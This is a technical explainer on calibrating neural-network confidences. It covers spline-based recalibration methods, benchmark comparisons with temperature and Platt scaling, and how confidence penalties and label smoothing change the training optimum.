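Let $s(t)$ be the confidence that a fraction $t$ of the predictions fall at or below, so that $s(0.5)$ is the median. With unlimited data, the cumulative count becomes

$$h(t) = P(Y = \hat Y,\ \hat p \le s(t))$$

A thin slice of the sorted predictions, from $t$ to $t + dt$, holds a fraction $dt$ of all predictions. Across the slice, $h$ rises by the fraction of all predictions that are both in the slice and correct. Dividing this rise by $dt$ gives the accuracy within the slice.

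For a proof, let $f$ be the density of the confidences. Then

$$h(t) = \int_0^{s(t)} r(x)\,f(x)\,dx \quad\Rightarrow\quad h'(t) = r(s(t))\,f(s(t))\,s'(t)$$

By the definition of $s(t)$, the probability of a confidence at or below $s(t)$ is $t$. Differentiating that statement gives $f(s(t))\,s'(t) = 1$, and so

$$h'(t) = r(s(t)) = P(Y = \hat Y \mid \hat p = s(t))$$

The recalibration map is therefore $\gamma(s) = h'(t)$, evaluated at the $t$ for which $s(t) = s$.

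The proof assumes that the confidences have a continuous distribution. This can fail in practice because very confident outputs may round to exactly 1. Sorting puts these tied predictions in an arbitrary order, so the slope across them no longer corresponds to a single confidence.

### A case in closed form

Suppose the confidences are uniform between 0.5 and 1, and the true accuracy is the square of the confidence. Then $s(t) = (1+t)/2$, and

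$$h(t) = \int_0^t \left(\frac{1+u}{2}\right)^2 du = \frac{(1+t)^3 - 1}{12}, \qquad h'(t) = \frac{(1+t)^2}{4} = s(t)^2$$

A confidence of 0.9 corresponds to $t = 0.8$, and the slope there is $1.8^2/4 = 0.81$, as it should be. Before recalibration, mean confidence is 0.75 and accuracy is $h(1) = 7/12$, or 0.583. The network is overconfident at every score below 1, so its KS error is the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, 16.7%.

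In this case $h$ is a cubic, but a natural spline can't reproduce it exactly. The second derivative of $h$ is $(1+t)/2$, which rises from 0.5 to 1, whereas a natural spline's second derivative must be zero at both ends. With unlimited data and six knots, the least-squares fit maps 0.9 to 0.82 instead of 0.81. It maps a confidence of 1 to 0.93, although those predictions are always right. The error at the ends shrinks roughly in proportion to the distance between knots, so using more knots helps.

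### Correcting more than the top class

The same steps work for the second-ranked class. One sorts the inputs by their second-largest probability and counts how often the second-ranked class was the true one. For the chance that the true class is among the top two, one sorts by the sum of the two largest probabilities and counts how often either was the true class. Gupta and colleagues see little value in comparing methods on the third rank and below, because those probabilities are close to zero for most inputs.

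Correcting only the top score can't change the accuracy, because the network picks its answer before the map is applied. But the corrected score and the remaining probabilities no longer sum to one. If (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) becomes (0.81, 0.06, 0.04), a user who needs a full distribution has to decide how to divide the missing 0.09 among the classes.

Correcting each rank with its own map can change the predicted class. Suppose the two largest probabilities for an image are 0.50 and 0.45. Suppose also that, on the calibration set, top-ranked answers with a probability of 0.50 were right 40% of the time, and second-ranked answers with a probability of 0.45 were right 42% of the time. The corrected scores are then 0.40 and 0.42, so the second class becomes the prediction.

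An appendix table in Gupta and colleagues' paper gives the accuracy of 13 networks after correcting every rank. Accuracy fell for eight of them, rose for four and stayed the same for one. No change exceeded 0.17 percentage points, or 17 images in a test set of 10,000. The effect is small, as one would expect if it mostly involves near-ties.

A later method, from *Instance-Wise Monotonic Calibration by Constrained Transformation* (2025), is designed to rule out such changes. It sorts an input's logits from smallest to largest, multiplies them by positive weights that never decrease along the list, adds offsets that never decrease either, and puts the results back in their original places. The paper claims that this always preserves the order of the classes. As stated, that holds only if the logits are non-negative. With weights of 1 and 3 and no offsets, logits of −2 and −1 become −2 and −3,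 which reverses their order. Adding a constant to all the logits so that the smallest is zero would fix this without changing the original softmax probabilities.

### What the spline doesn't guarantee

A probability must lie between 0 and 1, but an ordinary least-squares fit doesn't guarantee that the slope of $h$ stays in that range. Gupta and colleagues note that these limits can be added as linear constraints, which turns the fit into a quadratic program (a squared error minimised under linear inequalities). They tested this, but all their reported experiments used the unconstrained fit.

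Nor does the fit force the map to be increasing. The ten predictions from the earlier sections show both problems. Here are the recalibrated probabilities from natural splines with three and with six evenly spaced knots:

| Confidence | Outcome | Three knots | Six knots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | wrong | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 0.60 | right | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| 0.65 | wrong | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | right | 0.65 | 0.63 |
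| 0.80 | right | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.85 | wrong | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | right | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | right | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 0.98 | right | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| 0.99 | right | 0.94 | 1.07 |

With six knots, the two most confident predictions get "probabilities" above 1, and the map decreases between confidences 0.65 and 0.80. A prediction with confidence 0.80 gets a lower recalibrated score than one with confidence 0.60. The AUROC drops from 17/21 to 15/21, even on the data used for the fit. The three-knot map is increasing, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged.

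Ten predictions are far too few for six knots. With 5,000 calibration images, each piece of the curve covers 1,000 predictions, and at 90% accuracy the sampling error of the accuracy in one piece is about one percentage point. Errors of that size matter little where accuracy rises steeply with confidence. But many networks are almost always right on a large share of their predictions. The true curve there is nearly flat and close to 1, so a small error is enough to make the fitted map dip or exceed 1.

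The number of knots determines how much the method smooths. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues attribute the smoothness of the map to the stability of the cumulative function, but this is only part of the explanation. The raw cumulative count for the ten predictions rises by 0 or 0.1 at each step, so its slope is always 0 or 1. Differentiating brings back the noise that summing had hidden, and only the small number of knots removes it. With just two knots, however, a natural spline is a straight line, so it would give all ten predictions the same probability, about 0.75, and discard their ranking.

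Gupta and colleagues give no rule for choosing the number of knots. They used six in the main experiments, 13 in an appendix table of ECE values and 14 in another for the top two classes together. A user could choose the number by cross-validation, fitting splines with different numbers of knots on part of the calibration set and comparing a proper score, such as log loss, on the rest.

### Should the map be increasing?

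An increasing map preserves the ranking of the predictions. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) prove in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* that for two-class problems a map that never decreases preserves it nearly as well, because any threshold on the new scores selects the same cases as some threshold on the old ones, apart from ties. An increasing spline therefore has an advantage over temperature scaling when estimating whether the top answer is right, since temperature scaling can reorder predictions when there are three or more classes.

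But the map that minimises the expected value of a proper score is the true accuracy $r(s)$, which doesn't always increase with $s$. If a network is right more often at 0.7 than at 0.8, an increasing map can't assign the higher probability to 0.7. Requiring the map to increase therefore assumes that the network's accuracy doesn't fall as its score rises. This assumption is usually plausible, and with limited data the requirement prevents noise from creating a false reversal in the fitted map.

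Requiring the corrected probabilities to rise with the original ones improved results when Berta and colleagues used CatBoost, a method that builds classifiers out of decision trees, to recalibrate two-class models for tabular data. Splines are already much smoother than trees, so the requirement may help them less.

A small change to the fit would make Gupta and colleagues' map increasing. The map rises wherever the second derivative of $h$ is positive. In a cubic spline the second derivative is linear between knots, so it is non-negative everywhere if and only if every $m_j$ is, which gives $J - 2$ linear constraints. The slope is then lowest at $t = 0$ and highest at $t = 1$, so two more constraints, $h'(0) \ge 0$ and $h'(1) \le 1$, keep every output between 0 and 1. The fit remains a quadratic program, and with six knots it has four constraints on the second derivative and two on the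 slope.

### SplineCalib

An older method skips the cumulative count and fits a spline directly to the map from score to probability. Lucena (2018), in *Spline-Based Probability Calibration*, calls it SplineCalib. For a two-class problem with scores $x_i$ and outcomes $y_i$ of 0 or 1, it looks for the function $f$ that minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^n \big[y_i \log f(x_i) + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - f(x_i))\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\int f''(x)^2\,dx$$

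The first term is the log loss, and the second penalises curvature. The curve is nearly straight when $\lambda$ is large and can follow the noise when $\lambda$ is small. Lucena's printed formula omits the square on $f''$, presumably by mistake. The integral of $f''$ alone depends only on the slopes at the two ends, so it would not penalise wiggles in between. Berta and colleagues describe the method with the square.

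The algorithm picks up to about 200 knots from the observed scores and computes a set of natural-spline functions of each score. It then fits a logistic regression on them, with a penalty on the squared coefficients instead of the curvature. It chooses the penalty strength $\lambda$ by cross-validation. Because logistic regression models the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, the outputs always lie between 0 and 1, but they do not necessarily increase with the score.

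Unlike the cumulative method, SplineCalib is sensitive to the scale of the scores. An overconfident model crowds its scores near 0 and 1, and the true probability may change a lot between 0.99 and 0.9999. The map then needs a sharp bend, which the penalty discourages. Lucena's remedy is to stretch the scale first with what he calls the compact logit:

$$G_\epsilon(x) = \frac{1 - 2\epsilon}{2\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}}\,\log\frac{x}{1-x} + \frac12 \qquad \text{for } \epsilon \le x \le 1 - \epsilon$$

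Scores outside this range don't change. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, a score of 0.99 moves to 0.75 and a score of 0.999 moves to 0.87, widening the gap between them from 0.009 to about 0.13. Lucena sets $\epsilon$ to a power of ten at least ten times smaller than the smallest distance between any score and 1.

He tested the transformation on a naive Bayes model, a simple classifier that is typically overconfident. The model used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The log loss fell from 0.745 to 0.403 with the plain spline and to 0.393 with the transformed one. Isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function, reached 0.398. Like the cumulative spline, it depends only on the order of the scores, so the crowding doesn't affect it.

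With more than two classes, Lucena fits a separate map $f_k$ for each class, treating all the others as one, and then divides by the total:

$$\tilde p_k = \frac{f_k(p_k)}{\sum_j f_j(p_j)}$$

This assumes that the right correction for one class doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the others. Dividing by the sum also moves the probabilities away from their fitted values. If the separate fits give 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the first becomes 0.58, even though the estimate based on the data was 0.7. The predicted class can also change, because each class has its own curve. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, log loss fell from 0.436 to 0.363 and accuracy rose from 87.64% to 87.88%. Lucena suggests that accuracy improved because better probabilities more often favour the right class in borderline cases.

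The calibration set in that experiment took 10,000 of the 50,000 training images away from the network. To avoid this loss, Lucena also fits the calibrator by cross-validation:

1. Split the training data into five parts, and for each part train a network on the other four.
2. Use each network to predict the part it hasn't seen, which gives 50,000 predictions on unseen images.
3. Fit the calibration map to all of these predictions.
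4. Train a final network on all the data and apply the map to its outputs.

Log loss fell from 0.370 for the uncalibrated final network to 0.329, and accuracy rose from 88.86% to 89.04%. One drawback is that the method requires training six networks instead of one. Another is that the map comes from networks trained on only 80% of the data, and the final network may be overconfident to a different degree. Lucena acknowledges this mismatch and finds that it did not spoil the result here.

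SplineCalib is still available in Lucena's Python package. The ml-insights documentation page *SplineCalib Class* describes an option to put the knots on the log-odds scale, which serves the same purpose as the compact logit. In ml-insights' *Source code for ml_insights.splinecalib*, the squared penalty on the coefficients is still the default.

### Later spline calibrators

*Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) uses a method closely related to SplineCalib. It clips the log-odds of the scores to a fixed range, computes cubic spline functions of them with evenly spaced knots, and fits a regularised logistic regression. When data are scarce, the penalty pulls the curve towards Platt scaling, a logistic curve with only a slope and an offset. With more data, the curve becomes more flexible. This seems a better default than shrinking every coefficient towards zero, which in the limit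 would give all inputs the same probability. The method also gives a standard error for the fitted curve at each score. It does not force the curve to be monotone, and the paper claims only that the curves are approximately monotone for reasonable penalties.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado do enforce monotonicity. They first take a kernel-weighted average of nearby outcomes at each point of a grid. Then they fit a cubic spline to these averages, penalizing roughness and using linear constraints to keep the spline from decreasing. This is again a quadratic program, and any solution found is a global optimum. To keep the outputs between 0 and 1, they recommend fitting the spline to the log-odds. The user has to choose the kernel width, the number of spline functions and the strength of the penalty, whereas the cumulative method only requires choosing the number of knots.

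I-splines make the constraint simpler. As *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) explains, they are running integrals of M-splines, which are non-negative bumps that each have an area of one. Each I-spline therefore rises from 0 to 1 without ever falling. A sum of I-splines with non-negative weights never falls either, though it may end at a height other than 1. The Python package calibre has an I-spline calibrator that keeps the weights non-negative and uses cross-validation. Because weights can be zero, the map may still have flat stretches, where different confidences get the same probability and their ranking is lost.

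## Does spline recalibration beat simpler methods?

In the original tests on image networks, the cumulative spline of Gupta and colleagues usually gave slightly more accurate top-class confidences than temperature scaling. In a much larger benchmark from 2026, logistic formulas with two or three parameters did slightly better than either kind of spline. But that benchmark didn't test the cumulative spline on the task it was designed for, so the two results don't contradict each other.

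### The competing methods

For a two-class problem, let $p$ be the predicted probability of the positive class and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ the logistic function. Two popular methods are

$$\text{Platt scaling: } \sigma\Big(a\log\tfrac{p}{1-p} + b\Big), \qquad \text{beta calibration: } \sigma\big(a\log p - b\log(1-p) + c\big)$$

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both fit their parameters by minimising log loss on the calibration set. Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$, so Platt scaling can also shift all predictions towards one class. Beta calibration can also bend the curve differently near 0 and near 1. Quadratic scaling adds a squared log-odds term to Platt scaling. All of these methods can leave a calibrated model's predictions unchanged, for instance with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ in Platt scaling. A common variant of Platt scaling uses $p$ itself in place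 of the log-odds. No choice of $a$ and $b$ then returns $p$ unchanged, so this variant distorts even a perfectly calibrated model.

Other methods don't assume a formula:

- Histogram binning sorts the predictions into bins and replaces each one with the observed frequency in its bin.
- Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing step function with the lowest squared error. On the ten predictions from the earlier sections, it gives 0 to the least confident, 0.5 to the next two, 0.67 to the next three and 1 to the top four. A single mistake on new data at a predicted probability of 0 or 1 makes the log loss infinite.
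- Venn-Abers prediction fits isotonic regression twice for each new case, once assuming that its label is 0 and once assuming that it is 1. It then merges the two answers $p_0$ and $p_1$ into $p_1/(1 - p_0 + p_1)$, which avoids most of these extreme outputs.

With $K$ classes, vector scaling gives each logit its own slope and offset, for a total of $2K$ parameters. Matrix scaling computes each corrected logit from all the original ones and has $K(K+1)$ parameters, or about a million for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Dirichlet calibration fits the same kind of model to the log-probabilities and penalises the offsets and the interactions between classes. Any two-class method can be extended to more classes as Lucena's spline is, by fitting a separate map for each class (one-versus-rest).

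### The original tests

Gupta and colleagues compared their spline with temperature, vector, matrix and Dirichlet scaling on 13 network-dataset pairs. They also added the Dirichlet-style penalty to matrix scaling. The table shows top-class errors in percent. "SD" marks networks trained with stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training.

| Dataset and network | KS before | KS, temperature | KS, spline | ECE, temperature | ECE, spline |
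| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.75 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 1.22 | 1.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 SD | 4.10 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-40 | 5.49 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.39 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-32 | 4.48 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | 5.04 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 18.48 | 1.49 | 0.58 | 2.43 | 1.87 |
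| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 SD | 15.83 | 0.75 | 1.03 | 1.34 | 1.77 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-40 | 21.16 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.26 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet-32 | 18.78 | 1.13 | 0.93 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet-5 | 12.12 | 1.22 | 0.39 | 1.54 | 1.03 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 5.72 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 2.06 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 6.54 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 2.17 | 0.91 |
| SVHN, ResNet-152 SD | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.83 |

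The spline has a lower KS error than temperature scaling in 9 of the 13 pairs. Temperature scaling, which has a single parameter, removes more than 90% of the average KS error, reducing it from 9.5% to 0.79%. The spline reduces it to 0.55%.

The ECE results, with 25 bins, are less favourable to the spline. It beats temperature scaling in only 6 of the 13 pairs (it loses by 0.005 points on the CIFAR-100 Wide ResNet) and comes last of the five methods in four. Gupta and colleagues' claim that their approach "consistently outperforms all the baselines" on different measures isn't quite right even on ImageNet. For DenseNet-161, the largest gap in any bin was 5.4 points after temperature scaling and 6.3 after the spline.

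They also say that the spline came second wherever temperature scaling had the lower KS error, but it came last on the CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet. This also contradicts their claim that the spline beat matrix and Dirichlet scaling in every experiment. The ranking matters little, though, because the five methods scored between 0.27% and 0.37%, and sampling noise alone could give a perfectly calibrated network a KS error of up to about 0.3% on 10,000 test images.

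The ImageNet result is stronger. After the spline, DenseNet-161 had a top-class Brier score of 0.117. A calibrated network's Brier score is roughly the average of $s(1-s)$, so with 25,000 test images $\sigma_n$ is about 0.22% and the expected KS error is about 0.27%. The spline's KS error of 0.41% is compatible with perfect calibration. Temperature scaling's 0.74% is more than three times $\sigma_n$, which would be very unlikely for a calibrated network.

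The KS errors in the table can understate miscalibration. Before recalibration, the KS error and the ECE agree to within 0.15 points for all 13 networks, as they should if overconfidence is nearly universal. After temperature scaling, DenseNet-161 has a KS error of 0.74% but an ECE of 2.06%, because some of its confidences are now too high and others too low, and these errors partly cancel in the cumulative sums. The KS errors therefore understate the spline's advantage on ImageNet.

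On the smaller datasets, the spline's ECE may be higher because those results use 13 knots instead of six. With 13 knots and 5,000 calibration images, each piece of the curve covers about 417 images. At 70% accuracy, the sampling error in one piece's accuracy is about two percentage points, as large as the spline's ECE on the CIFAR-100 DenseNet. On ImageNet, with 25,000 calibration images, each piece covers about 2,080. The KS error is less sensitive to this noise because errors in neighbouring pieces can cancel.

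The spline had a lower KS error than temperature scaling in 7 of 13 pairs for the second-ranked class and in 8 of 13 for the top two classes together.

### CalArena

Berta and colleagues describe *CalArena* as covering nearly 2,000 experiments. Each experiment is one model's predictions on one dataset, and the seven parts contain 1,791 in total. All but 41 use tabular data. TabRepo supplies 1,352 experiments, with six classical models, such as random forests, and two neural networks. TabArena supplies 398 from newer neural models for tables, including several pretrained ones. The other 41 come from image networks, including older convolutional designs and vision transformers.

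Berta and colleagues summarise the post-hoc improvements in Brier score as a win rate, the share of competing methods that a method beats, averaged over experiments. The uncalibrated model counts as a competitor.

On two-class problems, the differences were small for TabRepo, where the best methods had win rates of around 0.6 and the uncalibrated model about 0.5. For TabArena, Lucena's spline, quadratic scaling and beta calibration all exceeded 0.7. Recalibration mattered most for image networks, where Platt scaling had the highest win rate, above 0.8, and the uncalibrated networks were below 0.2. Averaged over the three parts, quadratic scaling ranked first, followed by Platt scaling on the log-odds, beta calibration and Lucena's spline.

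With more than two classes, Lucena's spline also came fourth on average, behind structured matrix scaling, structured vector scaling and ordinary vector scaling. The structured versions add penalties whose strength depends on the number of classes and calibration examples. On the multiclass image problems, structured matrix scaling improved the Brier score by 0.052 on average, while plain matrix scaling, which has the same number of parameters but lacks these penalties, made it worse by 0.101.

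Berta and his three co-authors on the benchmark also developed quadratic scaling and the two structured methods. Their data and code are public, so others can check the rankings. However, the benchmark runs every method with fixed settings, and the developers of the spline methods might have chosen different ones.

The win rates don't show how large the improvements are. The next table gives the average improvement in Brier score, multiplied by 100, with each method's rank in brackets. Ranks are out of 20, or 10 for ImageNet, counting the uncalibrated model.

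| Part of *CalArena* | Experiments | Temperature scaling | Lucena's spline | Cumulative spline | Best method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabRepo, two classes | 832 | 0.24 (11) | 0.35 (2) | 0.30 (7) | Quadratic, 0.36 |
| TabArena, two classes | 314 | 0.14 (11) | 0.22 (5) | 0.23 (4) | Quadratic, 0.25 |
| Images, two classes | 13 | 2.81 (12) | 2.85 (9) | 1.73 (15) | Venn-Abers, 3.48 |
| TabRepo, multiclass | 520 | 0.41 (11) | 0.52 (4) | not run | CatBoost, 0.65 |
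| TabArena, multiclass | 84 | −0.02 (10) | 0.03 (1) | not run | Lucena's spline, 0.03 |
| Images, multiclass | 20 | 4.09 (8) | 4.39 (5) | not run | Structured matrix, 5.17 |
| ImageNet | 8 | 0.32 (3) | not run | not run | Ensemble temperature, 0.42 |

On tabular data, both splines beat temperature scaling on average and came close to the best method. But all the improvements on two-class tabular data were tiny. The largest for TabRepo was 0.0036, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.0039. One likely reason is that Berta and colleagues chose each TabRepo model's settings by validation log loss, which already penalises bad probabilities.

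They conclude that smooth maps systematically beat methods based on bins or steps. The tabular results support this, but the average improvements for image networks are less clear. On the two-class image problems, the average improvement was 0.030 for plain isotonic regression, 0.029 for Lucena's spline, and 0.026 for a version of isotonic regression that joins the steps with straight lines. With only 13 experiments, these differences are well within the uncertainty.

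The cumulative spline ranks low on the two-class image problems, probably because it spaces its knots evenly across the sorted predictions. A confident two-class network gives most inputs a positive-class probability near 0 or 1, so the true frequency of the positive class jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 within a small fraction of the sorted data. Six knots give five pieces that each cover 20% of the data, so the fitted curve spreads the jump over many predictions that were nearly certain and correct. The problem is milder for top-class confidence, because accuracy rarely starts near zero.

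The logistic methods are also faster than Lucena's spline. One-versus-rest Platt scaling was about a hundred times faster in the multiclass tests, where it ranked fifth.

### Many classes

Lucena's spline does worse against structured matrix scaling as the number of classes grows. On the TabRepo datasets with three classes, the spline won more often than not. When Berta and colleagues also included datasets with four, five and six classes, structured matrix scaling won more often overall. On the multiclass image problems, which include CIFAR-100, the spline was far behind.

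On ImageNet, the one-versus-rest approach requires 1,000 maps. Lucena's spline was too slow to include. Of the one-versus-rest methods that were fast enough, only Platt scaling improved on the uncalibrated networks. Ensemble temperature scaling, which averages the temperature-scaled probabilities with the original ones and a uniform distribution, performed best in almost every comparison.

Histogram binning with equal numbers of images per bin lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 74 percentage points. With ten bins, the top bin for any class holds a tenth of all images, but only about 0.1% of all images belong to that class. Even if all of the class's images land in the top bin, the corrected probability is only about 1%. Many classes then get nearly the same score, so the highest score no longer identifies the right one.

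A cumulative spline with a few evenly spaced knots would have much the same problem if fitted separately to every class. Gupta and colleagues avoid it by fitting one map to the top-ranked scores, whichever class they belong to. On ImageNet, this map is fitted to all 25,000 calibration images, whereas a map for a single class would have only about 25 images of that class.

### When calibration data come out of the training set

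In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) tested five recalibration methods, none of them a spline, on 21 classifiers and 30 two-class tabular datasets from TabArena. Venn-Abers prediction lowered log loss by 14.2% on average, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%. Beta calibration helped in 67% of cases and Venn-Abers in 63%. Platt scaling helped in only 50%, so its average reflects large improvements for some models. Isotonic regression slightly raised log loss but lowered the Brier score by 3.7%, as one would expect from a method that sometimes outputs 0 or 1.

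Manokhin and Grønhaug found that recalibration often worsened the log loss of strong models such as CatBoost and TabICL, a pretrained neural network for tables. But they took the calibration data out of the training set, so each recalibrated model was trained on fewer examples than the original it was compared with. They acknowledge that this makes it impossible to tell how much of the harm came from the recalibration itself. They also ran no significance tests.

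*CalArena* keeps the trained model fixed and changes only its outputs, so its results show whether recalibration helps once a held-out set already exists. Manokhin and Grønhaug's comparison is more relevant to someone deciding whether to set data aside. In that situation, the harm from a smaller training set can easily outweigh the gain from a better recalibration map.

The form of Platt scaling may also matter. On *CalArena*'s two-class TabArena problems, Platt scaling ranked second by average Brier improvement when applied to the log-odds and fourteenth when applied directly to $p$. If Manokhin and Grønhaug applied it directly to $p$, that would help explain why it did so poorly on models that were already well calibrated.

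### Why the rankings differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice between top-class and full calibration. On *CalArena*'s multiclass image problems, temperature scaling reduced the top-class ECE by 8.6 percentage points and Lucena's spline by 7.7, but the spline did more to improve the Brier score for the full probability vector. A separate map for each class can correct a network that favours some classes over others, which temperature scaling can't do. Such corrections can affect accuracy too. In Gupta and colleagues' results, matrix scaling raised the accuracy of LeNet-5 on CIFAR-100 from 33.6% to 37.6%, whereas a map applied only to the top score doesn't change accuracy.

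The choice of measure can matter even more. On the two-class TabRepo problems, equal-count histogram binning improved ECE the most of all 20 entries but had the worst Brier score, worse than with no recalibration. Lucena's spline ranked second on the Brier score but eleventh on ECE. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's results, a model that always predicted the overall class frequencies ranked first of 21 on a binned calibration index.

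The amount of calibration data determines how flexible a recalibration method can be. With 300 examples, each of the five pieces of a six-knot spline covers 60 predictions, and at 80% accuracy the sampling error in one piece is about five percentage points. That is larger than most of the calibration errors that remain after temperature scaling, so a method with one to three parameters is safer. With ImageNet's 25,000 calibration images, the sampling error is about 0.6 points, and the spline can correct calibration errors that a single temperature misses.

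## How does penalising confident outputs change what a network learns?

Unlike recalibration, a confidence penalty acts during training. The reason for using one lies in how ordinary training produces overconfidence.

### Why confidence keeps rising

Because log loss is strictly proper, a flexible enough network trained on unlimited data would learn the true probabilities, as *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) notes. But a real training set usually contains each input once, with one label. The loss on such a set is lowest when the network gives each of those labels a probability of 1, which requires infinite logits. Once a network classifies every training input correctly, it can always lower the loss by scaling up its logits.

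If the logits are again 2, 1 and 0 and the first class is the true one, tripling the logits lowers the log loss from 0.41 to 0.05. If the second class is the true one, tripling raises the loss from 1.41 to 3.05. When the network classifies every training example correctly, tripling always lowers the training loss. On test data that mixes these two cases, it raises the average loss whenever accuracy is below 82%.

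Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this growth never stops for linear classifiers when some linear rule classifies every training example correctly. Over $t$ steps of gradient descent, the weights grow in proportion to $\log t$, while their direction converges and the training loss falls like $1/t$. The log loss on a test example on the wrong side of the final boundary therefore grows roughly like $\log t$, so the average test loss can rise even while the error rate falls.

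Guo and colleagues saw this pattern in 2017 in a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. Late in training, the log loss on test images rose while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. They also found that calibration error grew with depth and width and shrank with weight decay, which penalises large weights. Calibration kept improving with more weight decay well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. They did not claim to have shown causation. Their finding also doesn't apply to every later design, since *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some newer families of networks are both accurate and well calibrated.

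Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs to see which test images cause the rise. After epoch 150, when the learning rate dropped, the average test loss rose entirely because of the misclassified images, while the loss on correctly classified images continued to fall. The outputs became more peaked, and so more confident, for both groups. Stopping training at the point of lowest calibration error improved calibration but led to a significantly higher test error.

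### The confidence penalty

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, subtract a multiple of the output's entropy from the loss. For an input with label $y$,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y - \beta H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. A larger $\beta$ therefore favours more evenly spread outputs.

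The effect on training comes from the gradient in the logits:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(-\log p_i - H), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i + \beta p_i\,(\log p_i + H)$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Since $H$ is the average of $-\log p_i$, the entropy term lowers the logits of classes that are more probable than this average suggests and raises the rest. For the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, with the first class correct and $\beta = 1$, it cancels most of the upward push on the first logit (from 0.33 to 0.05). It also reverses the push on the third logit, which now rises.

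Pereyra and colleagues wanted a penalty that is weak early in training, when fast learning matters, and strong near the end, when overfitting sets in. One way is to increase $\beta$ gradually. Another is to apply the penalty only when the entropy is below a threshold $\Gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y + \beta \max(0,\ \Gamma - H(p))$$

In the paper, this formula has a minus sign before $\beta$, which would reward low entropy instead of penalising it. In early tests the threshold made training converge faster, but it adds a second setting to tune. Most of the experiments used the penalty without the threshold.

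### What the penalised loss rewards

Suppose the true class probabilities for some input are $\pi$. Averaging the loss over the possible labels replaces $y_i$ with $\pi_i$ in the gradient. Setting it to zero gives

$$\pi_i = p_i\,\big(1 + \beta\,(H(p) + \log p_i)\big)$$

The expected loss is convex in $p$, so the solution with all $p_i$ positive is its only minimum. The optimal output equals $\pi$ only when all classes are equally likely, so the penalised loss is not a proper scoring rule. Over the relevant range the right-hand side increases with $p_i$, so the optimal output still ranks the classes correctly and the penalty need not reduce accuracy.

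With two classes, the formula simplifies to

$$\pi - p = \beta\,p(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $\pi$ and $p$ now refer to the more likely class. If the true probability is 0.80 and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal confidence is about 0.78. The shift never exceeds $0.224\beta$, so at this strength it is at most 2.2 percentage points. If the label is certain and $\beta = 1$, the optimal confidence is also about 0.78, although the network should be right every time.

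The same $\beta$ has a stronger effect when there are more classes, because the maximum entropy is higher. For a certain label, the logit of the correct class ends up $1/(\beta p_y)$ above the others, which gives these optimal confidences:

| Classes | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.99995 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.18 |

The thresholded version distorts less. If the true distribution has an entropy of at least $\Gamma$, the penalty is zero at that distribution and the optimal output matches it. With two classes and $\Gamma = 0.5$, this covers true probabilities up to 0.80. But with $\beta = 1$, every true probability from 0.80 to 1 gets the same output of 0.80, so those inputs can no longer be ranked by confidence.

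### Label smoothing

Label smoothing is older than the confidence penalty and more widely used. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced it to stop the logit gaps from growing without limit. It trains on targets that move a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability from the label to all classes equally:

$$y_i' = (1 - \varepsilon)\,y_i + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

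With 1,000 classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the labelled class gets a target of 0.9001 and every other class gets 0.0001. Training with these targets lowered the error rate on ImageNet by about 0.2 percentage points. The same paper mentions negative entropy as another possible penalty but does not test it.

Smoothing the labels is equivalent, up to a constant and a scale factor, to adding a Kullback-Leibler divergence to the log loss. Write $u$ for the uniform distribution. The two methods differ only in the direction of the divergence:

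$$\text{label smoothing: } -\log p_y + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, p), \qquad \text{confidence penalty: } -\log p_y + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, u)$$

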